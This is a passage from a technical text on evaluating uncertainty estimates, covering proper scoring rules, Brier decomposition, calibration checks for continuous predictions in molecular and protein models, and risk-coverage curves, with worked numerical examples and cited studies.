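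A plot of expected penalty against the true probability q shows how proper scores work. A forecaster who states q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which forms an arch. A forecaster who always states 0.9 has an expected score of 0.81 − 0.8q, a straight line that touches the arch at q = 0.9 and lies above it everywhere else. At q = 0.6, the line is at 0.33 and the arch is at 0.24, so overstating the probability adds 0.09 to the expected penalty. Other concave curves give other proper scores in the same way. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general characterization of proper scoring rules, in 1956, for events with finitely many outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery later extended it to outcomes of any kind.

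### Uncertainty, resolution and reliability

The average Brier score splits into three parts, which can be derived by grouping the test cases by stated probability. In the group with stated probability p, let c be the share of cases in which the event happened. Replacing q with c in the algebra above gives the group's average score as (p − c)² + c(1 − c).

Next, let m be the share of events in the whole test set, which is also the average of c over all cases. The average of c(1 − c) is then m(1 − m) minus the variance of c. Putting the pieces together,

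Brier score = m(1 − m) − average of (c − m)² + average of (p − c)².

The term m(1 − m) is the uncertainty, the score of a forecaster who states the overall rate every time. The average of (c − m)² is the resolution, which lowers the score when the model's predictions separate cases with different frequencies. The average of (p − c)² is the reliability, which equals the square of the L2 calibration error. Despite the name, a higher reliability term means worse calibration. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived the same split for every strictly proper score. For the logarithmic score, entropy replaces m(1 − m), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, replaces the squared differences.

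Suppose three models each answer 60% of the questions in a shifted test set correctly, and each assigns a probability that its answer is correct. Model X always assigns 0.6, and model Y always assigns 0.9. Model Z assigns 0.8 on half the questions and gets 80% of them right, then assigns 0.4 on the other half and gets 40% of them right.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
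| ECE (unlimited data) | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

All three have the same accuracy, and X and Z have the same ECE, but both proper scores rank Z first and Y last. Someone who can pass doubtful questions to a human expert can use Z's confidence to keep the half on which Z is right 80% of the time, but X gives no indication of which questions to pass on.

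The split also shows what recalibration can fix. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.6 turns Y into X, but no relabelling of X's single value can produce Z. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that for all proper losses, recalibration after training can reduce only the reliability term. They divide the remaining loss into grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to inputs with different true probabilities, and noise that the inputs cannot explain. In their example, a model always predicts 0.5, while the true probability is 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the rest. The model is perfectly calibrated, but 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25 is grouping loss. Testers can seldom measure grouping loss directly because it depends on the true probability for each input.

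The fault in the earlier two-region model, which gave a probability of 0.80 in both A and B, is grouping loss. Its Brier score on the 90–10 mixture is 0.1600, compared with 0.1564 for a model that gave the true rate in each region. Calibration error missed this fault, and the Brier score differs by only 0.0036 because B makes up a tenth of the inputs. It would take about 1,000 labels from the mixture for this difference to reach two standard errors. On B alone, the difference is 0.032 and about 120 labels are enough. A proper score is an average over the test distribution, so large errors in a rare region can have little effect on it.

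Estimating the three terms is harder than estimating the score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* points out that the split is useful only if several cases share a stated probability. If every prediction is different, each group contains one case, c is always 0 or 1, and the reliability term equals the whole score. The tester then has to bin the predictions, which brings back the bias of binned estimates. The overall score needs no binning, and comparing two models' scores case by case gives a precise estimate of the difference. If X and Z give the same answers to 300 questions, the difference of 0.04 between their scores has a standard error of about 0.01.

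Published Brier scores also follow different conventions. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards and sum the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so a score of 0.24 on a yes-or-no question becomes −0.48.

### Comparing scores across test sets

The uncertainty term depends on the test data, so a worse score on shifted data does not show that a model's calibration has worsened. Suppose a model states 0.95 on familiar inputs and 0.60 on shifted ones, and is right at those rates. It is perfectly calibrated on both, but its Brier score rises from 0.0475 to 0.24. Another model states 0.99 on easy inputs and is right only 90% of the time. This model is overconfident, but its score of 0.098 is far better than the first model's 0.24 on shifted inputs. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they are computed on exactly the same set of cases.

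Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which compare a forecast with a reference such as the overall rate. For the Brier score, the skill is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the reference score. X has a skill of 0, Y of −0.38 and Z of 0.17. But a skill score also depends on how much the inputs reveal about the outcome. If heavy cloud removes all evidence from a set of satellite images, even the best possible model has zero skill on them. Comparing several models on the same shifted data is therefore safer than comparing one model's scores on different shifts. Gneiting and Raftery also note that skill scores are generally improper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

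Scoring only the confidence in the top answer can also mislead, because the uncertainty term then depends on the model's own accuracy. Consider a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes that gives each class a probability of 0.001 on every image. It is right 0.1% of the time, so the Brier score of its confidence is about 0.001, which is nearly perfect. Its Brier score summed over all classes is 0.999, which reflects that its predictions carry no information about the image. This problem did not arise with X, Y and Z because they had equal accuracy. When models differ in accuracy, the tester should score the full distribution over answers.

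### Rare confident errors

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.999 to 0.999999 doubles its logarithmic penalty from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises its Brier penalty only from 0.998 to almost 1. In a test with 1,000 questions, ten wrong answers with a confidence of 0.999999 add 0.14 to the average logarithmic score and 0.01 to the average Brier score. A single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the average logarithmic score infinite.

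As a result, the two scores can rank models differently. Suppose model W states a confidence of 0.9999 on half the questions and gets 90% of them right, and states 0.3 on the other half and gets 30% right. Its Brier score is 0.155, much better than X's 0.24, but its logarithmic score is 0.77, worse than X's 0.67. W separates easy questions from hard ones well, but its overconfidence raises its logarithmic score more than that separation lowers it. Bröcker notes that different proper scores are guaranteed to give the same ranking only in special cases, for example when two forecasts are both calibrated and one contains all the information in the other.

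A theorem by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss, helps in choosing a proper score. Someone deciding whether to act on a forecast will act if the probability exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Under mild conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of the losses at all thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at t = 0.5 and about 1,000 at t = 0.999. It therefore suits someone who will let a system act unsupervised only at extreme confidence. The Brier score is the better guide for decisions near even odds, and its average depends less on a few cases.

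Reporting both scores takes little extra work. Some testers cap stated probabilities, for example at 0.001 and 0.999, to keep the logarithmic score finite. For yes-or-no events, the capped score is still proper but no longer strictly proper. The cap can determine the result, so testers should report it.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasts after a disaster, but if a test includes only cases in which a disaster happened, the best strategy is always to predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official over the lack of a warning before the earthquake. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

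One simulation compared three forecasters on 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and noise, and overall the outcomes followed a standard normal distribution. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and the spread of the noise. The unconditional forecaster knew only the overall distribution. The extremist knew what the perfect forecaster knew but shifted every forecast upwards by 2.5. For a continuous quantity, the logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the outcome.

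| Forecaster | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, top 5% of outcomes only | Weighted proper score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist scored by far the worst across all outcomes but the best on the top 5%. This reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the noise was small enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the top 5%.

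The same thing happens with yes-or-no events when a tester keeps all the failures but only some of the successes, perhaps to balance the test set. Suppose the true probability of failure is 0.1, and the tester keeps every failure but only one success in ten. Failures then make up 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 53%, of the remaining cases. A model that predicts the true probability of 0.1 now looks badly miscalibrated, and a model that predicts 0.53 gets the best score. The extreme case is a test set containing only inputs that a model is known to have gotten wrong. The model's accuracy on that set is zero by construction, so any confidence above zero counts as overconfidence.

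Selecting cases by their inputs does not cause this problem. Each selected input has the same chance of each outcome as before, so a model's best strategy is still to state that chance. A tester may score a model only on images with more than half cloud cover, or give such images extra weight. Selecting by the prediction is also sound, such as taking every answer with a stated confidence above 0.9. To compare two models, the tester needs to score both on the same selected cases.

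Sometimes we want to evaluate forecasts of extreme outcomes in particular. The last column of the table does this with a weighted score that stays proper. If the outcome is in the top 5%, the penalty is the ordinary logarithmic score. Otherwise, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome falling outside the top 5%. The extremist is now penalized for false alarms and drops back to last place. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar weighting for single-number forecasts.

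Weighting a score does not necessarily make a test more sensitive. Lerch and colleagues compared the true normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one. For thresholds far out in the tail, tests using the unweighted logarithmic score detected the difference more often than tests using the weighted scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains this result. When one of two candidate distributions is true, the most powerful test compares their logarithmic scores on all the data.

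### Uncertainty about a probability

All the scores so far evaluate a single probability, so they cannot separate noise from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it has either two heads or two tails and thinks these are equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, so they get the same score. But the first person is uncertain only because the toss is random, while the second is uncertain only about which coin it is, and would know after one toss.

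Some models are meant to express this difference with a second-order prediction, a distribution over possible values of the probability. The first person's distribution puts all its weight on 0.5, while the second person's puts half on 0 and half on 1. Researchers have proposed many loss functions for training such models on ordinary data, which has one observed outcome for each input.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss of this kind could encourage honest second-order predictions in the way that proper scores encourage honest probabilities. Their answer was negative, and the core of the reason is short. Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting the distribution R when the outcome is y. Someone whose real belief is a distribution with mean m expects the loss

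m × L(R, 1) + (1 − m) × L(R, 0).

The expected loss of a report depends on a person's belief only through its mean, m. Both people in the coin example have m = 0.5, so every report has the same expected loss for both of them, and the same reports are best for both. No loss can therefore make each person's true belief the unique best report, so no strictly proper second-order score exists for single outcomes.

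This argument assumes only that the loss compares the reported distribution with one outcome, and that the forecaster tries to minimize the expected loss. The theorem for classification in the paper's January 2023 version excludes even scores that are proper but not strictly proper, under either of two sets of conditions. The first set requires the loss to be almost continuous and to rank reports by the average probability they give to the observed outcome. The second covers losses that favour flatter distributions, and also restricts how the loss varies between classes. Bengs and colleagues say that the two sets do not cover every possible loss. The part of the theorem that relies on the first set also seems too strong. For yes-or-no outcomes, a Brier score applied to the mean of the reported distribution meets those conditions. This score ignores the distribution's spread, but it is still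 proper because an honest report is never worse than another.

This result matters in practice for evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output a second-order distribution directly. Many of these methods add a penalty to the loss for departing from a uniform distribution, multiplied by a constant that the developer chooses. Bengs and colleagues explain that too small a constant pushes the network towards concentrated distributions and too large a constant pushes it towards flat ones. The reported epistemic uncertainty therefore depends partly on the developer's choice. They conclude that learning a second-order distribution requires a prior, a starting belief that the data alone cannot supply.

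Proper scores can still measure how much epistemic uncertainty a model reports. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the reduction in expected loss from learning the true probability. With the Brier score, this is the variance of the model's distribution over that probability. The variance is 0 for someone certain that a coin is fair, and 0.25 for someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to always land heads or always land tails. But the calculation uses only the model's own distribution, so it cannot test whether that distribution is right.

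Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test of epistemic uncertainty that uses single outcomes, but it too checks only the mean of each reported distribution, not the spread. The paper calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs with the same reported distribution over an event's probability, the event happens as often as that distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. It can expose a model that reports a narrow distribution around 0.5 for some inputs and a wide one around 0.5 for others, if the event happens 40% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. But a model that reports that each coin in a bag of fair coins is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed still passes, because its mean probability of heads is 0.5 and heads come up half the time.

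### Scoring several outcomes together

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) shows that it takes at least two tosses of the same coin to distinguish the two coin beliefs. The person who believes the coin is fair gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 0.25. The other person gives 0.5 to two heads, 0.5 to two tails, and 0 to mixed results.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, score this with the logarithmic loss of the whole sequence. If the coin has two heads, the believer in a fair coin has a loss of 10 × log 2, or 6.93, after ten tosses, while the other person's loss is only log 2, or 0.69. If the coin is fair, the second person's loss becomes infinite as soon as both sides have come up. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which concerns losses computed from one outcome at a time. But it only partly solves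 the problem. The score for two tosses depends only on the mean and variance of a belief, so it cannot separate beliefs that agree on both. Scores for longer sequences depend on more of the distribution.

Joint predictions also matter for decisions. Suppose someone wants as many heads as possible in ten tosses and can use either a fair coin or one that is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Tossing the fair coin gives 5 heads on average. Trying the unknown coin once, then keeping it after heads and switching after tails, gives 7.25. Under a model that treats the unknown coin's tosses as independent, trying it has no expected benefit. Wen and colleagues also prove a general bound for rewards between 0 and 1. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal joint prediction and the model's is d, then a decision based on the model's prediction gives up at most √(2d) in expected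 reward, or 0.2 when d = 0.02. A tester can compute the joint loss from data but usually not d, because the ideal prediction is unknown.

In the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues compared seven methods on randomly generated yes-or-no classification problems with two-dimensional inputs. They knew the true probabilities, so they could measure how far each method's predictions diverged from them, both for one outcome and for ten outcomes together. Four of the methods show the pattern.

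| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss, one outcome | Loss, ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling from the posterior (SGMCMC) | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

An ordinary ensemble, a popular way of estimating epistemic uncertainty, barely improved on a single network. Adding a fixed random function to each member cut the joint loss by a quarter, while accuracy, ECE and the single-outcome loss hardly changed. In a decision task, performance correlated strongly with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly with the quality of single-outcome predictions. The test inputs in these problems came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the ranking may not hold far from the training data.

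Joint scoring becomes harder with more complex inputs. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) imagine a bag with a huge number of different coins. Ten random draws will almost never include the same coin twice, so scoring the ten tosses jointly reveals almost nothing more about a model's epistemic uncertainty than scoring them separately. If one coin is tossed ten times instead, a model that wrongly believes all the coins share one unknown bias gets the best possible score, because the test never involves a second coin.

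Osband and colleagues' solution, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and draws all ten outcomes from those two. In a simple statistical model with five or more input dimensions, ten outcomes drawn this way separated an optimal predictor from an uninformed one by a factor of two, while even 10,000 outcomes at random inputs did not. They call the method a heuristic because a model could do well on pairs of inputs and badly on larger groups.

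With real data, the obstacle is getting more than one independent outcome per input. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train models on pairs of answers to the same question, such as labels from two randomly chosen people for an ambiguous image. They prove that a model whose predictions of such pairs are calibrated also gives the correct mean and variance of the true probabilities among inputs it does not distinguish. A tester can apply the same idea to all the images to which a model gives a probability of 0.5 for "cat". If both labels are "cat" for a quarter of them, the variance of the true probability is 0.25 − 0.5² = 0, and the uncertainty is all noise. If both are "cat" for half of them, the variance is 0.25, and each image has a definite answer that the model fails to predict. The calculation fails if the second person copies the first or if both share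 a mistake.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a related guarantee that, under its stronger form of calibration, a model's estimate of the noise is right on average over all inputs with the same prediction. Like ordinary calibration, these guarantees apply to a particular distribution of inputs.

Joint scoring can nevertheless detect appropriate uncertainty in a far region where an ordinary calibration test cannot. In Young's construction with the hidden bit, a model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 but also predicts that all the labels at the unseen input will be the same has a joint loss of 0.69 on ten labels, while a model that treats them as ten coin tosses has a loss of 6.93. But the ten labels reveal only one hidden bit, so they cannot show whether even odds were right. A model that had given the correct value 90% would have had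 a lower loss, 0.11. To check the odds, a tester needs labels from many regions whose unknowns are independent.

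## Checking uncertainty about continuous quantities

Many proxies predict a number, such as the reward for an answer or the strength with which a molecule binds to a protein. Such a model usually outputs a distribution for each input, most often a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. The tester has only one measured value to compare with each distribution. Four checks are common, and a model can pass some and fail others.

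### Four checks applied to one prediction

Suppose a model predicts a binding strength of 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a laboratory then measures 7.9.

Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside a model's stated prediction intervals. To check it, the tester does the following:

1. Choose several levels, such as 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%.
2. Compute the central interval at each level for every prediction. With a normal distribution, these intervals extend 0.67, 1.28, 1.64 and 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the mean.
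3. Count the share of measured values inside the intervals at each level, and compare it with the level.

In the example, the 90% interval runs from 6.18 to 7.82 and misses the measured value, while the 95% interval runs from 6.02 to 7.98 and contains it. Coverage below the stated level means the model is overconfident. A common summary is the average absolute gap between level and coverage, which some papers also call ECE. Other studies report only one level. For example, *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026), which compares models of drug properties, plots the absolute gap at 90%. That gap does not show whether the intervals were too wide or too narrow, or whether coverage was right at other levels.

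The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability the model gave to values at or below the measured one. Here it is 0.96, because 7.9 lies 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the stated distributions are right, the histogram of PIT values is flat between 0 and 1. A U shape means the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means the predictions are too high or too low. *MUBen* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of molecular models, summarizes the same information by comparing the share of PIT values below each of several thresholds with the threshold itself.

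The PIT histogram can reveal a bias that central intervals miss. Suppose every measured value lies above its prediction, and the sizes of the errors match the stated normal distributions. Every central interval then has the right coverage, but all the PIT values are above 0.5.

The third check asks whether errors are larger where the model says they will be. The tester sorts the predictions by stated standard deviation, divides them into K bins of equal size, and computes two numbers in each bin. RMV is the square root of the average stated variance, and RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. The expected normalized calibration error is

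ENCE = (1/K) Σ_b | RMV(b) − RMSE(b) | / RMV(b).

A value of 0.2 means typical errors differ from the stated ones by 20% on average. The example prediction would contribute a squared error of 0.81 and a stated variance of 0.25 to its bin.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how good the whole distribution was, combining accuracy and uncertainty in one number. For every possible threshold, it takes the Brier score of the model's probability that the outcome is at or below that threshold, and it adds these scores up over all thresholds. It is a proper score, and lower is better. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an error of z standard deviations,

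CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The example prediction scores 0.63. Had the model stated a standard deviation of 1.0, it would have scored 0.54. The score has the same units as the measurement, and for a forecast without any spread it equals the absolute error. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, print the normal formula with the opposite sign, so anyone copying it from there should check that the scores come out positive.

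### The same uncertainty for every input

A model can pass the first three checks without giving any indication of which predictions to doubt. Suppose 90% of inputs are near the training data and 10% are far from it. Errors on near inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and errors on far inputs follow one with standard deviation 3.28. A constant model states the same distribution of errors for every input, namely the pooled distribution of all of them. Its 90% interval extends 1.96 to each side of every prediction, which covers 95% of near values and 45% of far ones. Overall coverage is

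0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

Coverage is also exact at every other level, and the PIT histogram is flat. The stated variance, 1.98, equals the average squared error, so ENCE is zero apart from sampling noise. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2021) and *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) both warn that predicting the same uncertainty for every input can give a perfect ENCE.

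The table compares this model with one that makes the same predictions but gives the right distribution in each region. It includes the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty whenever the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval.

| | Near inputs | Far inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
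| Coverage of 90% intervals, constant model | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, varying model | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| CRPS, constant model | 0.57 | 2.11 | 0.72 |
| CRPS, varying model | 0.56 | 1.85 | 0.69 |
| Interval score, constant model | 4.3 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| Interval score, varying model | 4.1 | 13.5 | 5.1 |

The varying model does better on both scores, but the overall CRPS differs by only 4%. The interval score differs more because it depends on the tails, where the constant model is wrong. As in the earlier two-region example, the remedy is to test the far inputs separately. A random sample of 300 labelled inputs would contain about 30 far inputs, enough to distinguish 45% coverage from 90%.

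A small shortfall in overall coverage can also hide a large shortfall in part of the data. In *CalPro* (2026), the 90% intervals of ordinary ensembles covered about 86% of the measured values on one protein task with shifted test data. If the intervals covered 90% of the values for nine tenths of those proteins, they would have covered only about half of the values for the remaining tenth.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the stated uncertainties divided by their mean, so it is zero if a model states the same uncertainty for every input. Lakara and colleagues combine it with ENCE in a single score. Scalia, Grambow and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* that a high coefficient does not show that the variation is informative. A model that chose its uncertainties at random could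 have a high coefficient. They also note that recalibration can make almost any stated distribution pass the coverage check, even if its uncertainties are unrelated to the errors. Such a model would fail the binned variance check, because its errors would be no larger in the bins with high stated uncertainty.

These weaknesses matter when a reward depends on a model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) trains a molecule generator on rewards computed from predicted properties and their uncertainties. The paper calls the predictions trustworthy partly because the average coverage gap on a test set was below 0.1 in most cases. In the near–far example, a constant model that predicted a normal distribution with the right overall variance would pass that threshold with an average gap of about 0.07,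 although its 90% intervals would cover only 52% of far values.

### Disagreements on proteins and molecules

*Kermut* (Groth, Kerrn and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gaussian process to predict how mutations change a measured property of a protein, with a normal distribution for each prediction. Across 174 datasets, the average gap between stated and actual coverage was 0.051, and ENCE was 0.170. These two figures are on different scales, so the calibration curves are more informative. On four example datasets, coverage stayed close to the stated levels, but the plots of error against stated uncertainty were less clear. Errors rose with uncertainty on three of the datasets, while calibration was poorer on the fourth, especially when the test mutations were at positions absent from the training data. Groth and colleagues conclude that the uncertainties are trustworthy overall, but that it is harder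 to know whether to trust an individual prediction.

Sampling noise may explain part of the difference. The smallest of the four datasets has 165 protein variants, so each of its five test sets holds 33. With five bins, each bin would contain six or seven variants, and even a perfectly calibrated model with normal errors would have an expected ENCE of about 0.2. Coverage is less noisy because it is calculated from every prediction at each confidence level.

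The two checks also gave opposite rankings of the two models in the hardest test, where Groth and colleagues trained on proteins with one mutation and tested on proteins with two. Kermut's average squared error on the double mutants was 0.805, compared with 0.103 when the training data included double mutants. Kermut still had a smaller coverage gap than a simpler Gaussian process, but a worse ENCE. In all the easier settings, Kermut was better on both measures.

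ProteinNPT, a competing neural network, showed roughly the reverse pattern. Its uncertainties were far too small, but its errors were often larger when its uncertainties were larger. Rescaling might therefore correct its coverage, whereas rescaling cannot make a constant uncertainty informative.

Scalia and colleagues compared the checks on about 132,000 small organic molecules, using networks that predict each molecule's enthalpy of formation. Very high uncertainties were rare, so the upper end of the error plot, which covers the predictions a user most needs to check, was based on few molecules. Scalia and colleagues could not tell whether the deviations there came from bad uncertainty estimates or from too little data.

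Another test used molecules whose core structures did not occur in the training data. The average error of an ensemble of 15 networks rose from 0.74 to 1.21 kcal/mol, its largest coverage gap grew from 6 to 13 percentage points, and its ENCE rose by 80%. The stated uncertainty did not increase enough to match the larger errors. In this test, both checks showed worse calibration and ranked the three methods under study in the same order.

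Busk and colleagues found a sharper conflict. They trained ensembles of five networks on one of two molecule collections, QM9 and the more diverse PC9, and tested them on molecules found only in the other. Before each test, they rescaled the uncertainties using molecules that occur in both collections.

| Training → test | Average error (eV) | ENCE | Quantile error | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
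| QM9 → QM9 | 0.010 | 0.072 | 0.108 | 1.73 |
| PC9 → PC9 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.118 | 2.20 |
| QM9 → PC9 | 0.419 | 0.022 | 0.413 | 0.63 |
| PC9 → QM9 | 0.117 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.56 |

The quantile error sums the squared gaps between the stated and observed shares of values below each quantile, so it measures how far the PIT histogram is from flat. The ensemble that moved from QM9 to PC9 had the best ENCE and the worst quantile error. Busk and colleagues attribute this to errors that were not normally distributed. This can happen as in the near–far example, where a constant normal distribution with the right variance has 50% intervals that cover 61% of the values and 99% intervals that cover only 97%.

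The ensemble that moved from PC9 to QM9 did well on both checks, but its uncertainties varied little and ranked the predictions poorly. An ensemble can therefore have a good ENCE under shift even if its uncertainties have lost much of their information about which molecules to doubt. For the move from QM9 to PC9, the rescaling multiplied the stated variances by 135 on average, so the good ENCE there is no evidence that the original uncertainties were adequate.

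### Heavy-tailed errors

A few very large errors can dominate an average of squared errors. In the near–far example, the far tenth of the inputs contributes more than half of the average squared error, so a small sample's result depends heavily on how many far inputs it happens to include. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) shows that this makes variance-based checks unreliable on many chemistry and materials datasets.

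Pernot compared two tests of overall calibration. One checks whether the average squared error equals the average stated variance. The other divides each error by its stated standard deviation, squares the result, and checks whether the average is 1. A correct model satisfies both conditions, but the tests disagreed on five of nine published datasets. On a later collection of 33 datasets, they agreed on 14.

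Simulations showed that the confidence intervals were partly to blame. Pernot generated calibrated datasets of 5,000 points each and tested them with 95% bootstrap intervals, which should accept a calibrated dataset 95% of the time. When the stated uncertainties had very heavy tails, the first test accepted fewer than 80%, while the second still accepted about 95%. When the scaled errors had very heavy tails, both accepted only about 65%. The tests can also accept a dataset they should reject. One of the 33 real datasets had a huge average squared scaled error but passed because its confidence interval was so wide.

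Pernot therefore prefers the test based on scaled errors, with some reservations. Sorting predictions into bins by stated uncertainty, as ENCE does, makes the stated variances within a bin similar, but the errors can still have heavy tails.

Coverage is much less sensitive to extreme values, because an error of 10 standard deviations counts as one miss, the same as an error of 2. For the same reason, it cannot show how large the misses are. CRPS is more sensitive than coverage but less sensitive than the logarithmic score. For a normal distribution, an error of 10 standard deviations adds about 9.4 standard deviations to CRPS and 50 to the logarithmic score.

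Checking coverage at several levels can reveal heavy tails. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) predicts how cells change their gene activity in response to drugs whose core structures are new to the model. Errors rose steadily with stated uncertainty across ten bins, although the correlation for individual predictions was only 0.33. The uncertainties were somewhat too small, so the study multiplied them all by one number, chosen on two thirds of the data so that 68% of true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. On the remaining third, 68.0% fell within one standard deviation, but 93.8% fell within two, compared with 95.4% for a normal distribution, so misses beyond two standard deviations were about a third more common than they should have been.

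### Choosing between the checks

Scalia and colleagues recommend the binned variance check when every bin has enough data, because it links stated uncertainty directly to error and is harder to satisfy by recalibration. They recommend coverage when some ranges of uncertainty contain few cases, as is true of most tests on unfamiliar inputs.

Wibbeke and colleagues compared metrics on 26 datasets and found that they often disagreed about whether recalibration had helped, which lets a researcher pick whichever metric makes the results look best. They judged ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) the most dependable, though Pernot's results are a reason for caution about ENCE when errors have heavy tails. If coverage reaches the stated level, CWC is the average interval width divided by the range of the measured quantity. If coverage falls short, CWC is that value multiplied by 1 +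 exp(50 × shortfall), where 50 is the usual setting. Coverage of 88% instead of a stated 90% makes the score 3.7 times as large. With 300 labels, coverage has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so chance alone can easily cause such an increase.

The interval score has no such jump. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) tests fitted formulas on inputs outside the range of the data they were fitted to. It reports the interval score together with coverage and width, because a model can always raise its coverage by widening its intervals. It gives the average width only for problems where coverage reached at least 88%. A method that succeeds only on easy problems could therefore look precise, so the width should be read alongside the share of problems that qualified.

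A constant baseline makes any of these scores easier to interpret. The tester keeps the model's predictions but replaces its stated uncertainties with the pooled distribution of errors from a separate labelled sample of the same kind of inputs. If the model's own distributions do not beat this baseline on CRPS or interval score, the test gives no evidence that they help identify which predictions to doubt.

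## Selective prediction and risk-coverage curves

Many users of a model need to know which answers to accept and which to pass to a person, not the model's exact probabilities. In selective prediction, the model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and declines otherwise. The share of inputs it answers is the acceptance rate, and the error rate among those answers is the selective risk. Most papers call the acceptance rate "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of prediction intervals.

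### Drawing the curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible acceptance rate. To draw it from a set of labelled predictions, the tester does the following:

1. Sort the predictions from most to least confident.
2. Accept only the first, then the first two, and so on until all are accepted.
3. At each step, compute the share of predictions accepted and the error rate among them.
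4. Plot the error rate against the share accepted.

Each step corresponds to one setting of the threshold. At the right-hand end, the model answers everything, so the selective risk equals the overall error rate. If all the errors are among the least confident predictions, the curve stays at zero for most of its length. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is roughly flat. For numerical predictions, the tester can use the average squared error instead of the error rate.

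*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second curve based on generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs, including those the model declined. Suppose a model makes five predictions and one is wrong. The table gives both risks when the wrong prediction is the most confident and when it is the least confident.

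| Predictions accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, error most confident | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Generalized risk, error most confident | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Selective risk, error least confident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Generalized risk, error least confident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

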